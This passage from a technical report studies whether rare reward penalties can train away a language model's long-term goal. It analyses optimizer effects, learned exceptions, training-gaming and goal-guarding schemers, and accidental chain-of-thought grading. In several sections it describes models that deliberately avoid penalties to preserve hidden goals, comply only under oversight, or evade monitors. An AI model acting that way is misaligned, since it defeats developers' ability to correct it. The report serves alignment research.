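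When conflicts are rare, p is about f·B, where B is the batch size. The push therefore grows as √f, and the penalty still cancels. The weight moves about 3.2 times as fast if conflicts are ten times as common, but no faster if the penalty is ten times as large.

### When other episodes set the denominator

Most weights also receive gradients from ordinary episodes, and these can dominate V. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a simple case in which the average gradient is constant, the random noise is much larger, and Adam has β₁ = 0. V then stays close to the variance of the noise, so each step is the current gradient multiplied by the learning rate and divided by a constant. The average step is again proportional to the average gradient, and therefore to f·c.

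If θ is the weight, the background noise in a batch is σ/√B, and the average change per step is −α·f·m·√B/σ. At a fixed learning rate, larger batches therefore increase the average push, whereas under plain gradient descent they left it unchanged. The noise floor does not change, because the random change over T steps is about α·√T, and dividing the accumulated push by it gives f·m·√(BT)/σ, as before.

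We can find where increasing the penalty stops having an effect by replacing V with its average, (σ² + f·v)/B + (f·m)², and calculating the average step. The table gives the size of this step as a multiple of the learning rate, starting from f = 1/10,000 and c = 1, with q = 0.9, σ = 0.1 and batches of 1,000.

| Increase | Applied to the penalty c | Applied to the frequency f |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
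| 10 times | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 100 times | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 times | 0.11 | 0.91 |

The first tenfold increase works equally well whether it is in the penalty or the frequency. Beyond that, a larger penalty mostly increases the denominator of Adam's update, and its effect levels off at 0.11. The turning point is again near c = 39, where f·v equals σ². A higher frequency keeps helping until the weight moves by nearly one learning rate per step, which is about as fast as Adam moves a weight whose gradient is perfectly consistent.

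How much this matters in a real run depends on σ, which nobody seems to have measured for this kind of behavior. At f = 1/10,000 and c = 1, conflicts dominate the denominator only if σ is below about 0.0026.

### When a rare large gradient loses to frequent small ones

In the case considered so far, no other episodes consistently push θ in the opposite direction. If everyday tasks reward the goal even slightly, Adam can both reduce the effect of a large penalty and move θ in the wrong direction.

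Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) constructed the standard example in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*. The loss depends on a single number x between −1 and 1. It is C·x on every third step, with C greater than 2, and −x on the other two. The slopes over three steps add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the best choice is x = −1. Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²) ends up at x = +1, the worst point available.

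With C = 3, β₂ is 0.1. Once V has settled into its three-step cycle, its square root is about 2.87 when the large gradient arrives, and 1.31 and 1.04 on the next two steps. The large gradient moves x by −3/2.87, or −1.05 learning rates, and the small ones move it by +0.76 and +0.97. The net movement is +0.68 learning rates every three steps, whereas plain gradient descent would move x by −1. With the same β₂, raising C to 10 only makes the three moves cancel almost exactly.

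That β₂ is far below what anyone uses, but conflicts are also far rarer than one step in three. Suppose a gradient of size C arises once every n steps, a gradient of −1 arises on all the others, and β₁ is still 0. The large gradient moves the weight by −α/√(1 − β₂). It also leaves V at about (1 − β₂)·C², which then shrinks by a factor of β₂ per step, so k steps later the opposing move is about α/(√(1 − β₂)·C·β₂^(k/2)). (What remains in V from earlier conflicts scales both sides equally.) The two directions balance when:

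C = β₂^(−1/2) + β₂^(−2/2) + … + β₂^(−(n−1)/2)

Under plain gradient descent they balance at C = n − 1. The penalty gradient has to exceed these values for the weight to move the right way:

| Conflict once in | Plain gradient descent | Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | Adam, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 99 | 102 | 460 |
| 1,000 steps | 999 | 1,300 | 5 trillion |
| 10,000 steps | 9,999 | 295,000 | over 10¹⁰⁰ |

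When the gap between conflicts is short compared with Adam's averaging window, Adam requires a penalty only slightly larger than plain gradient descent does. Once the gap is several times longer than the window, the required penalty grows exponentially, because the conflict's contribution to V decays and the opposing steps return to full size. The largest values arise from assuming a weight with no random noise. Ordinary noise would keep V roughly constant and move the required penalty back toward n − 1.

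### The reply to the counterexample

Reddi and colleagues proved that for any constant β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails, even when the data come in random order. All the commonly reported settings satisfy that condition, yet Adam works well in practice. In *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) explained the discrepancy by the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. The earlier proof fixes β₁ and β₂ and then picks a problem on which Adam fails, whereas a practitioner starts with a problem and then tunes the settings. For a fixed problem, they proved that Adam reaches the neighborhood of a critical point (a place where the gradient is zero) if β₂ is large enough and β₁ < √β₂. With a small β₂, it can still diverge.

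How large β₂ must be depends on the data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, give a sufficient threshold of the form:

β₂ ≥ 1 − O((1 − β₁^n)/n⁵)

Here n is the number of minibatches in the data set, so it is larger when batches are small. Several pretraining studies they collected did find that small batches need a higher β₂. They also trained small image classifiers with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂. Errors were low at high β₂ for almost every β₁, and about 1.4 times higher in a region where both were small.

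This reply gives only limited reassurance about rare conflicts. If one minibatch in 10,000 contains a conflict, n is at least 10,000 and n⁵ is at least 10²⁰, so the theorem would require a memory of that order, up to an unknown constant. The threshold isn't claimed to be tight, and the table above suggests that a memory about as long as the gap between conflicts is enough. Even that would require a β₂ of 0.9999, while the large language models listed earlier used 0.95. A developer who tunes β₂ for the average loss has no particular reason to choose a value that suits rare conflicts.

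Heilman and Mohanty have since shown that, for every β₁ and β₂, Adam fails on the repeating slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1 if δ is small enough. They show that AdamW and the newer optimizer Muon fail on the same pattern, and for Adam they also prove a version in which the slopes arrive in random order. But because δ has to be small, the penalty only barely outweighs the two opposing slopes, and the wrong answer raises the average loss only slightly.

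As a remedy, Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the largest V seen so far instead of the current one. The opposing steps then stay small after a conflict, and the threshold returns to n − 1. According to Heilman and Mohanty, Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad. AMSGrad is also not a complete solution, since *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) describes a simple problem with a curved loss in which AMSGrad settles at a local maximum.

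### Clipping

Gradient-norm clipping limits the length of the whole batch gradient. If the length exceeds a threshold, clipping scales the gradient down to the threshold and keeps its direction. GPT-3 and Llama 2 were trained with a threshold of 1.

For example, suppose the ordinary episodes in a batch produce a gradient of length 0.6, and a single conflict adds a component of length 0.1 at right angles to it. The total length is about 0.61, below the clipping threshold of 1. With a tenfold penalty, the conflict's component is 1.0 and the total is about 1.17, so clipping reduces the component to 0.86. With a hundredfold penalty, clipping reduces the component from 10 to just under 1, about ten times its original size rather than a hundred. It also shrinks the ordinary episodes' gradient by about nine-tenths, so the model learns much less from them. A hundred separate batches, each with one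 conflict at the original penalty, would add up to the full hundredfold effect without any clipping.

PPO limits something else, the change in an action's probability. In the form that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write down, it maximizes the following for each token:

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

Here A is the advantage, r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the batch, and ε sets the clipping range. On the first update from a batch, r is 1 and clipping has no effect. On any later updates from the same batch, if ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

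If the choice is a single token and q = 0.9, an attempt in which the model declines can raise the probability of declining from 10% to 12%. The attempt then stops contributing, however large the penalty was, though leftover momentum and other episodes can still raise the probability further. Each new batch resets the limit, so conflicts spread over many batches can change the probability more than one conflict with a very large penalty. At the learning rates common in reinforcement learning, though, a conflict averaged with 999 other episodes may never reach the limit.

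*DAPO* (2025), a training method for language models, sets the upper limit farther from 1 than the lower limit. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), this is meant to raise the probability of unlikely, exploratory tokens. Declining is an unlikely choice if the model nearly always acts on its goal. With an upper limit of 1.3 instead of 1.2, one batch could raise the probability of declining from 10% to 13% rather than 12%.

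### Group normalization

GRPO can remove the penalty size from the update altogether. After subtracting the group's average reward, it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that in a conflict k of the N attempts decline, the other N − k act on the goal, and their rewards differ only by the penalty c. The standard deviation is then c·√(k(N − k))/N, and the advantages are:

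declining: +√((N − k)/k)

acting on the goal: −√(k/(N − k))

Neither the advantage for declining nor the advantage for acting depends on the penalty c. In a group of eight attempts where one declines, the advantages are +2.65 for declining and −0.38 for acting, whether the penalty is 1% of the reward range or all of it. The trigger frequency f still has its full effect, because it determines how many such groups a batch contains.

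Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a related identity for tasks with right and wrong answers. The GRPO update from a group of N answers points from the wrong answers toward the right ones, with a multiplier of √(k(N − k))/N, where k is the number of right answers. For large groups, the average multiplier approaches √(q(1 − q)) instead of the q(1 − q) of a plain policy gradient. GRPO therefore also reduces the slowdown near q = 1. At q = 0.99 with groups of eight, its average multiplier is about 0.026, compared with 0.0087·c without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a small penalty of c = 0.1, the GRPO multiplier is about 30 times larger.

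The cancellation is complete only if nothing else distinguishes the attempts. Suppose half of them decline, and their rewards also vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average gap in advantage between declining and acting is then:

c / √(0.3² + (c/2)²)

This value is 0.33 for c = 0.1, 1.71 for c = 1 and 2.00 for c = 10. It is roughly proportional to the penalty when the penalty is small, but soon reaches a ceiling as the penalty grows.

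Liu and colleagues object to the division because it gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, whose rewards barely vary within a group. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps the subtraction but drops the division, which restores the f·c rule. They point out that reinforcement learning more commonly normalizes advantages over a whole batch. That also preserves most of the penalty's effect, since one conflict in a batch of 1,000 adds only about c²/1,000 to the variance. If ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, the penalty would have to be nine or ten times the reward range to double the variance.

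Neither variant is always better for a rare conflict. Dr. GRPO takes advantage of a large penalty, while GRPO gives a stronger training signal when the penalty is small or the model almost always acts on its goal. In a simulated run on 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Developers may not notice the difference in ordinary results. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares several variants on a 1-billion-parameter model over 80 steps and two random seeds. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544, against 0.526 for the standard method, a gap no larger than the spread between seeds.

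### Groups that give no signal

If every attempt in a group makes the same choice, no form of group comparison produces an update, however large the penalty is. Such groups are common even in ordinary training. Using recorded success rates on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight attempts would produce no update.

A larger group is more likely to contain both choices. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO gets 95% of its large-group gradient from 11 attempts when the probability of success is 50%, but needs 69 attempts when it is 5%. With eight attempts at a 5% probability of success, GRPO gets only 54% of that gradient.

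DAPO discards silent groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. If 44% of groups are silent, this gives the average batch about 1.8 times as many useful groups, and useful conflicts increase by about the same factor. But the filter does not select for conflicts. At q = 0.99, about 92% of groups of eight are silent, so it still takes roughly 13 conflicts on average to produce one mixed group.

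DAPO's formula requires a group to contain both correct and incorrect answers. If acting on the goal slightly lowers the reward but leaves the answer correct, a filter that follows this formula literally would discard a group in which every answer is correct, even though the rewards differ.

The method of Osband described earlier, the Delightful Policy Gradient, is stranger still in its treatment of penalty size. Its multiplier for each gradient is:

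1 / (1 + e^(−A·ℓ))

where A is the advantage and ℓ is the negative log-probability of the action. At q = 0.9 this favors a larger penalty. Raising c from 0.1 to 1 increases the expected push more than fifteenfold, because the rare attempts that decline count for more. At q = 0.01, however, the same increase in c lowers the expected push by about 60%. The model rarely acts on its goal by then, and the costlier the failure is, the more strongly the method suppresses its gradient. Osband notes that the method changes the average direction of the update, so a larger sample doesn't undo this. The trigger frequency still multiplies the result.

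### Showing conflicts more often

A developer who knows what a conflict looks like can avoid most of these problems by including conflicts in more episodes. Raising f from 1/10,000 to 1/100 in the running example uses 1% of the episodes. Under plain gradient descent, the final act rate falls from 0.89 to 0.013. The number of episodes needed for the push to match the noise falls from about 124 million to about 13,000. Most batches then contain a conflict, so even an optimizer with a short memory retains information from one conflict to the next.

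In importance weighting, the developer oversamples rare events but multiplies each one's gradient by its natural frequency divided by its frequency in training, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) studied this approach for reinforcement learning with rare events, in simulators where their probability can be changed. The method suits a developer who wants an accurate estimate of how a system performs in its natural environment.

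When the goal is to remove a behavior, weighting the conflicts to correct for oversampling loses much of the benefit of oversampling them. Suppose the developer raises the frequency from f to f′ and weights each conflict by f/f′. The average push is still f·m. The conflicts' squared gradient falls from f·v to f²·v/f′, so their own noise shrinks, but the background noise remains. With f = 1/10,000 and f′ = 1/100, the episodes needed to overcome the conflicts' own noise fall from 81,000 to about 810, while the total needed stays near 124 million. The total rises by about 1% because the run contains fewer ordinary episodes and each gets a slightly larger weight. Oversampling without weights changes what the developer is optimizing, which is the aim here.

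Either way, the developer has to know which conflicts to show. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith considers this kind of training before a model has situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own position in training. He thinks it wouldn't be very hard to include episodes that penalize a model for pursuing curiosity or power, and that a model that isn't training-gaming would "just go for it and get modified."

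He thinks the most important obstacle is the variety of possible goals. Without tools for reading a model's goals from its internals, developers may find it too difficult to think of every ambitious long-term goal that correlates with reward. They may also not know when situational awareness begins. A model that has learned to predict text may already be close to it, which leaves little time beforehand, and some long-term goals could form only afterward.

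Oversampling is also limited by the share of episodes a developer can devote to conflicts. If that share is 1%, divided equally among 100 known kinds, each kind has a frequency of 1/10,000. This is below the noise floor in the running example, unless training against one kind also affects the others. A kind the developer didn't think of stays at its natural frequency.

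## Opposing rewards, narrow exceptions and models that avoid the penalty

According to the penalty argument, training should remove a long-term goal or shorten its horizon to the current episode. But the calculations so far cover only behavior, since θ is the log-odds that the model acts on its goal in a conflict. A model could stop writing impassioned letters and still care about the next century. The formula for the expected update also assumes that the goal has no effect on reward in ordinary episodes. If it does have an effect, θ could rise instead of fall.

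### When everyday reward outweighs the penalty

Suppose that acting on the goal earns the model an extra b in each ordinary episode, again as a share of the reward range, and that the same θ controls its behavior in ordinary episodes and in conflicts. The expected update becomes:

E[Δθ] = η·[(1 − f)·b − f·c]·q(1 − q)

The act rate falls only if f·c is greater than (1 − f)·b. With f = 1/10,000 and c = 1, an everyday benefit b of 1/10,000 of the reward range cancels all but one ten-thousandth of the penalty's effect. Doubling b produces a push about as strong as the penalty's alone, but in the opposite direction. The penalty alone took about 1.2 million steps to lower the act rate from 90% to 1%. With the doubled benefit, the act rate rises from 90% to 99% over the same number of steps.

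Longer training helps when noise hides the penalty, because the signal-to-noise ratio grows as √T, but it only strengthens the goal when everyday reward outweighs the penalty. With Adam, training can strengthen the goal even if the penalty is larger on average, as in the counterexample of Reddi and colleagues. Developers would struggle to distinguish an outweighed penalty from one hidden by noise using rewards alone. If scores vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 0.3, they would need about 18 million episodes from each of two models to reduce the standard error of the difference in mean score to 1/10,000.

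The everyday benefit b of a beyond-episode goal depends on what training could replace the goal with. Carlsmith notes that discussions of scheming often mention goals like curiosity and power, which are useful in many episodes, but that this doesn't mean training rewards pursuing them beyond the episode. If training can easily switch the model to a short-term version of the same goal, b is only the long-term version's advantage over the short-term one, which is probably close to zero. Otherwise, b is everything the goal adds to ordinary performance, which could easily be more than 1/10,000.

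### Small costs in every episode

The everyday effect can also be a disadvantage. Carlsmith argues that a schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. It might also choose to spend effort on sabotage in the meantime.

To estimate how much compute a model uses to decide to do well in training, he imagines a network that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. If the decision takes at least ten of them, it uses about 0.1% of the compute that could have gone toward earning reward. He calls this calculation "very initial and hazy," and he is unsure how it applies to models that reason in parallel or have a memory. For example, a model that stored its conclusion wouldn't need to derive it each time.

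The gradient depends on reward, not compute, so comparing the extra reasoning with conflicts requires converting compute into reward. Suppose that doubling the compute would raise the average score by 0.02. Losing 0.1% of the compute to extra reasoning would then lower the score by about 0.00003 per episode, an everyday loss we call a. This exceeds the average loss from conflicts when f is below about a/c, which is 1 in 35,000 if c = 1. Conflicts would then reduce reward more than the extra reasoning does at f = 1/10,000, but less at f = 1/100,000.

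A developer can directly set the trade-off between reasoning length and reward by penalizing length. With a penalty of 0.1 for every 10,000 tokens, thirty tokens of extra reasoning reduce the reward by 0.0003, three times the average reward lost to conflicts at f = 1/10,000.

Although a cost in every episode sounds easier to learn from than a rare one, the opposite may be true when the averages are equal. The choice to do the extra reasoning comes up in every episode, so ordinary variation in reward adds noise to its gradient every time. If rewards vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of 0.3, the push matches this noise after:

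n = 0.3² / (a²·q(1 − q))

For a = 1/10,000 and q = 0.9, this is 100 million episodes. A conflict with f = 1/10,000 and c = 1 has the same average penalty, but takes only 81,000 episodes if ordinary episodes don't disturb θ. With background noise of σ = 0.1, it takes about as many episodes as the everyday penalty.

Carlsmith also considers whether a model with a distant goal might be worse at its tasks. He imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other is working for a large payment to spend on making paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first, but he finds the argument fairly speculative as applied to AI and gives it little weight.

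### A weaker goal or an exception to it

Even if the penalty is large and frequent enough to change behavior in conflicts, it might leave the goal mostly intact. To see how, split θ into two parts:

θ = S + X

The model uses S, which represents its long-term goal, wherever that goal is relevant. X represents an exception to the goal that applies only in conflicts, and it starts at zero. Outside conflicts, the log-odds of acting on the goal equal S.

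Changing S or X by the same amount has the same effect on θ, so a conflict produces the same gradient for each. But each has its own effective step size:

E[ΔS] = −η_S·f·c·q(1 − q)

E[ΔX] = −η_X·f·c·q(1 − q)

The ratio of the two changes is η_S/η_X at every step, so S accounts for η_S/(η_S + η_X) of the total change in θ. The trigger frequency and the penalty size cancel out of the ratio, so they affect how fast θ falls but not S's share of the decrease.

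Both updates approach zero as q does. Lowering the act rate in conflicts from 90% to 1% reduces θ by 6.79, from 2.20 to −4.60. If the step sizes are equal, S falls by 3.40, and the act rate outside conflicts ends at 23%. If η_X is nine times η_S, S falls by only 0.68, and the model still acts on its goal 82% of the time outside conflicts. Lowering the act rate in conflicts further, from 1% to 0.1%, would take more than seven times as many steps as lowering it from 90% to 1%, and would reduce the 82% only to 78%.

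The step sizes depend on what the network already represents. Suppose S is the product of a weight and a feature that is active whenever the long-term goal is relevant, and X is the product of another weight and a feature that is active only in conflicts. Each step size is then proportional to the square of its feature's strength, so if the conflict feature is three times as strong as the goal feature, X's step size is nine times S's. A network that can't yet tell conflicts from other situations has no conflict feature, so the gradient acts mainly on the goal. A more capable network may already represent something like "this answer will score badly," which would make an exception easy to learn.

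Noise also favors the exception. Ordinary episodes add noise to S, but not to X if the conflict feature is inactive in them, so the push on X exceeds the noise in X after far fewer episodes than it takes for S.

An everyday benefit makes the division more extreme because it acts on S but not on X. Once the exception has brought q close to zero, the conflict penalty barely affects S, but the benefit still pushes it up. With enough training, S rises again, and the model acts on its goal almost always outside conflicts and almost never in them. This happens for any positive b, even one much smaller than f·c, so the earlier condition on f·c and b determines what happens to the goal only if the model can't learn an exception. An everyday penalty has the opposite effect, since avoiding conflicts doesn't remove it.

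*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in real language models. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave much more widely, and the paper studies three interventions meant to reduce this. They reduced or eliminated the misbehavior on existing tests, but could leave the model misbehaving in response to cues that resemble the training data. In that case the exception is the misbehavior rather than the good behavior, so the result supports the general idea that training can make behavior depend on context, but not any particular ratio of step sizes.

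### Several kinds of conflict

Training on more varied conflicts changes the goal more relative to any one exception. Suppose there are K equally common kinds of conflict, and each kind updates only S and its own exception. The ratio of the change in S to the change in any one exception is then K·η_S/η_X.

The table shows what happens when η_X is nine times η_S and training continues until the act rate in every kind of conflict has fallen from 90% to 1%.

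| Kinds of conflict | Share of the change that falls on the goal | Final act rate outside conflicts | Steps needed, relative to one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 82% | 1 |
| 10 | 53% | 20% | 5.3 |
| 100 | 92% | 1.7% | 9.2 |

With 100 kinds, training nearly eliminates the goal, but it takes about nine times as long because each exception gets a hundredth of the conflicts. A run that is barely long enough to teach one exception would be too short to remove the goal this way.

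This effect has a close parallel in *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post about when training produces a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward. In its toy model, an AI can approach each task with or without such reasoning. Training changes three quantities in each environment: how often the AI reasons about reward, how well it performs when it does, and how well it performs otherwise. Updates in one environment also carry over to others, by default more strongly to similar ones.

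If all the environments are alike, the equations have the same form as for a single environment, but learning is faster. For example, if each environment passed on a tenth of its update to every other, then with 100 environments each would get 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times its own update. Skills that don't transfer would get no such boost. Reasoning about reward takes over above some critical number of environments if it starts with a performance advantage and transfers well while local skills barely transfer. The less often the AI reasons about reward at the start, the higher that number is, and the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

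*Physics of RL* acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic. It assumes that transfers add up linearly, that a single number represents the tendency to reason about reward, and that each episode either contains such reasoning or doesn't. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help attempts that do involve thinking about it. The post reports simulations but no experiments on language models, so for now it is a source of hypotheses rather than evidence. It says that developing the mathematics further probably isn't worthwhile until someone has validated some of its features, and suggests doing this by building simple language models in which researchers can measure or set the performance advantage and the transfer.

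The parallel also shows a weakness in the case for variety. The table is based on the assumption that each kind of conflict needs its own exception. If the model learns to work out what the grader will reward, that one habit could cover all 100 kinds. X would then be as widely shared as S, and the goal's share of the change would fall back to 10%.

### Avoiding the penalty on purpose

A model that habitually predicts what the grader will reward is already close to training-gaming. With an ordinary learned exception, the gradient trains the model not to act on its goal in conflicts after doing so has lost reward. A training-gaming model can predict that acting on its goal would lose reward and might lead to changes in that goal, so it can avoid the penalty even in kinds of conflict it has never encountered.

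The model then partly controls the act rate q. If it acts on its goal in only 0.1% of conflicts, the example run with f = 1/10,000 contains about 1,000 conflicts and one penalty, and the expected change in θ over the 10,000 steps is about −0.001. Raising the trigger frequency a hundredfold would only bring this to about −0.1, and if the model detects that conflicts have become common, it can act on its goal even less often.

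In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, part of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives the usual account of why a model would do this. A model with a beyond-episode goal will usually promote it better if agents with that goal survive and have power later. The account also depends on the goal-guarding hypothesis, which is that if the model optimizes for reward during training, the goals that survive will be ones it would want to promote.

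Carlsmith considers it "at least non-obvious" that training-gaming protects goals as well as this account requires. He especially doubts the extreme version, in which goals "crystallize" once training-gaming begins. The one-parameter model supports this doubt. Training-gaming removes the push from the penalty but not the background noise, which in the example still moves θ by about 0.32 in a typical run. Such changes in S could weaken or strengthen the goal, and similar changes in a real network could alter its content.

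Training favors training-gaming only if conflicts are frequent enough. A model that acts openly on its goal loses an average of f·c·q per episode, while a training-gaming model's extra reasoning reduces its reward by a. With a = 0.00003, c = 1 and q = 0.9, training-gaming earns more reward if f is 1/10,000, but less if f is 1/100,000. At the lower frequency, training would slightly favor the model that acts openly on its goal, even though it is occasionally penalized.

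### Selection among motives

One can treat a model as a mixture of complete policies, each with its own motive, instead of treating its goals as numbers that gradually rise and fall. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training may change which policy a model expresses without changing the policies themselves. The paper describes this mechanism as a clean special case of the behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in 2025.

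The behavioral selection model predicts an AI's motives by identifying which patterns of thinking lead to actions that give those same patterns influence in deployment. Patterns that do well by this standard include seeking reward for its own sake, scheming for reward as a means to power, and a patchwork of narrower habits that happen to score well in training. All of them can produce the same behavior during training, and so earn the same reward, but they may behave very differently afterward.

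In the mathematical version, softmax gives weights to whole policies instead of probabilities to single actions. The update to a policy's score has the same form as before:

(weight of the policy) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results for exact gradients. The weight of any policy that earns less than the maximum eventually goes to zero. Among policies tied for the maximum, one that starts with more weight than another keeps extending its lead. Both results follow from the formula, since tied policies have the same advantage but the one with more weight gets a larger update.

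To apply this to reward conflicts, suppose a model starts as a mixture of three policies:

- a short-term policy, which has no beyond-episode goal, with 6% of the weight
- an open policy, which has a long-term goal and acts on it in conflicts, with 90%
- a guarded policy, which has the same long-term goal but declines in conflicts in order to protect it, with 4%

The short-term and guarded policies earn the same reward, and the open policy earns f·c less. Solving the equations shows that by the time the open policy has fallen to 1%, the short-term policy has about 91% and the guarded policy about 8%. If the guarded policy instead starts with 6% and the short-term policy with 4%, the guarded policy ends with about 91% and the short-term policy with about 8%. The penalty removes the open policy in both cases. A smaller f or c slows this but doesn't change which of the other two policies ends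 up with more weight.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates the same mechanism and adds the effect of sampling. When two actions had equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, runs came to favor different actions depending on which one the policy sampled early. Runs differed more with small batches and a high learning rate. Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way, and leaves open how much the results depend on the softmax formula.

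The tie breaks if guarding the goal lowers reward even slightly in ordinary episodes. With a reduction of 0.00003 per episode, the guarded policy no longer earns the maximum, and with enough training it disappears even if it started ahead. Carlsmith describes a strong form of this possibility, in which training first produces a model with long-term goals and then keeps changing it until it seeks reward only within the episode. But the gradient driving that change might be very weak. In the one-parameter example, an average reward loss of 0.0001 per episode, more than three times as large as the one above, took over a million steps to lower the act rate to 1%.

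### Whether the goal or the strategy changes first

If a model with a long-term goal loses reward in conflicts, training can change the goal or lead the model to pursue the same goal more carefully. The goal is more likely to change while the model doesn't yet understand its training, because the model can't avoid a penalty it doesn't foresee. For models that seek reward, the Redwood Research post gives further reasons to expect the goal to change before the model becomes more careful. On-episode and beyond-episode reward seekers both want reward and differ mainly in whose reward they care about, so a small change in what the model regards as itself might turn one into the other. A beyond-episode reward seeker is also tempted to help other copies, which exposes it to more penalties. If it cares about other copies but only about the near future, it has no reason to resist an update whose effects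 come later.

Geodesic suggests another reason. An honest motive and a scheming one can both lead to good behavior in training, but a schemer sometimes defects. The honest motive is then more consistently associated with the rewarded behavior and may gain weight even from a small initial share. The effect depends on how often the schemer defects and how much reward it loses when it does. If conflicts occur in one episode in 10,000 and a guarded policy defects in 1% of them, it loses an average of one-millionth of the reward range per episode, even when c = 1.

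The goal might also disappear without a penalty. In a footnote to his discussion of extra reasoning, Carlsmith considers a model that stores the conclusion that it should do well in training. Gradient descent might be able to fix that conclusion in place and discard the goal that led to it.

There are also good reasons to expect the strategy to change first. According to the Redwood Research post, a reward seeker already has to model how developers oversee it, so it understands much of what it needs to guard its goal. If the beyond-episode version of the motive develops first, it also has a defender's advantage. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning could strengthen a model's tendency to comply only under oversight, even though the reward did not favor it.

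Carlsmith gives a more general argument, which he calls the "nearest max-reward goal" story. When a model first understands its training, its goal probably doesn't earn the maximum reward, so gradient descent will push it toward whichever maximum-reward goal is easiest to reach. Many long-term goals would give it a reason to do well in training, so one of them is likely to be nearby. But a suitable short-term goal may be nearby too, since earlier training aimed at one. For example, a model that wants round gold things on the current episode needs only a small correction to want gold coins instead.

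He thinks a relatively strong objection to this story is that gradient descent moves in small steps. It can turn a concern for gold coins on the current episode into a concern for gold coins over all time only if the gradient reflects the benefit of that change. This would happen most naturally if each small step increased reward.

The same objection applies to shortening a horizon. A model whose goal covers the next thousand years may write the same letter as one whose goal covers all time, in which case no gradient favors the shorter horizon. The penalty can weaken the goal overall or teach an exception to it, but it can't gradually shorten the horizon from all time to five minutes unless the intermediate horizons lead to different behavior in conflicts.

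The trigger frequency f affects how much of the goal remains when the model begins to guard it. Suppose this happens halfway through the 10,000-step run, and that until then the gradient only weakens the goal rather than teaching an exception. With η = 1, c = 1 and f = 1/100, the act rate has fallen from 90% to about 3%, so little of the goal is left to guard. With f = 1/10,000, the act rate is still 89.6%. If the model then declines to act in nearly every conflict, the remaining 5,000 steps have almost no effect on the goal. A model with early situational awareness would begin guarding the goal sooner.

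## Evidence from training runs with weak or rare signals

So far, this report has used illustrative values for the effective step size, the background noise and the ease of learning an exception. Training runs with weak or rare signals give a better idea of how real models respond. None of the runs below involved a beyond-episode goal, so their relevance depends on how closely they resemble a rare reward conflict.

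### Chains of thought graded by accident

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to look for misbehavior. Many try to keep it from affecting the reward, because a model penalized for mentioning a bad intention may learn to hide the intention without giving it up. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had accidentally shown chains of thought to the systems that compute rewards. If a model sometimes writes something in its chain of thought that these systems penalize, the affected episodes act like reward conflicts, because writing it lowers the reward only in those episodes.

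Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview reports a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but the 8% figure covers only Mythos Preview.

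The trigger frequency f could be far below 8%, because some reward code, such as a program that checks a spreadsheet's total, gives the same score whatever reasoning the model wrote beforehand. But in some cases the reward code included preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them, and their scores could well have depended on the reasoning.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning. Replacing the reasoning text with a paraphrase did not hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems, so the model apparently did not rely on a hidden code in the text to solve them. But on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Neither result isolates the effect of the error, because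 Mythos Preview differs from its predecessors in many other ways.

OpenAI found cases of accidental chain-of-thought grading by building a system to detect it and applying that system to past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected graders were language models that read transcripts and scored them. OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

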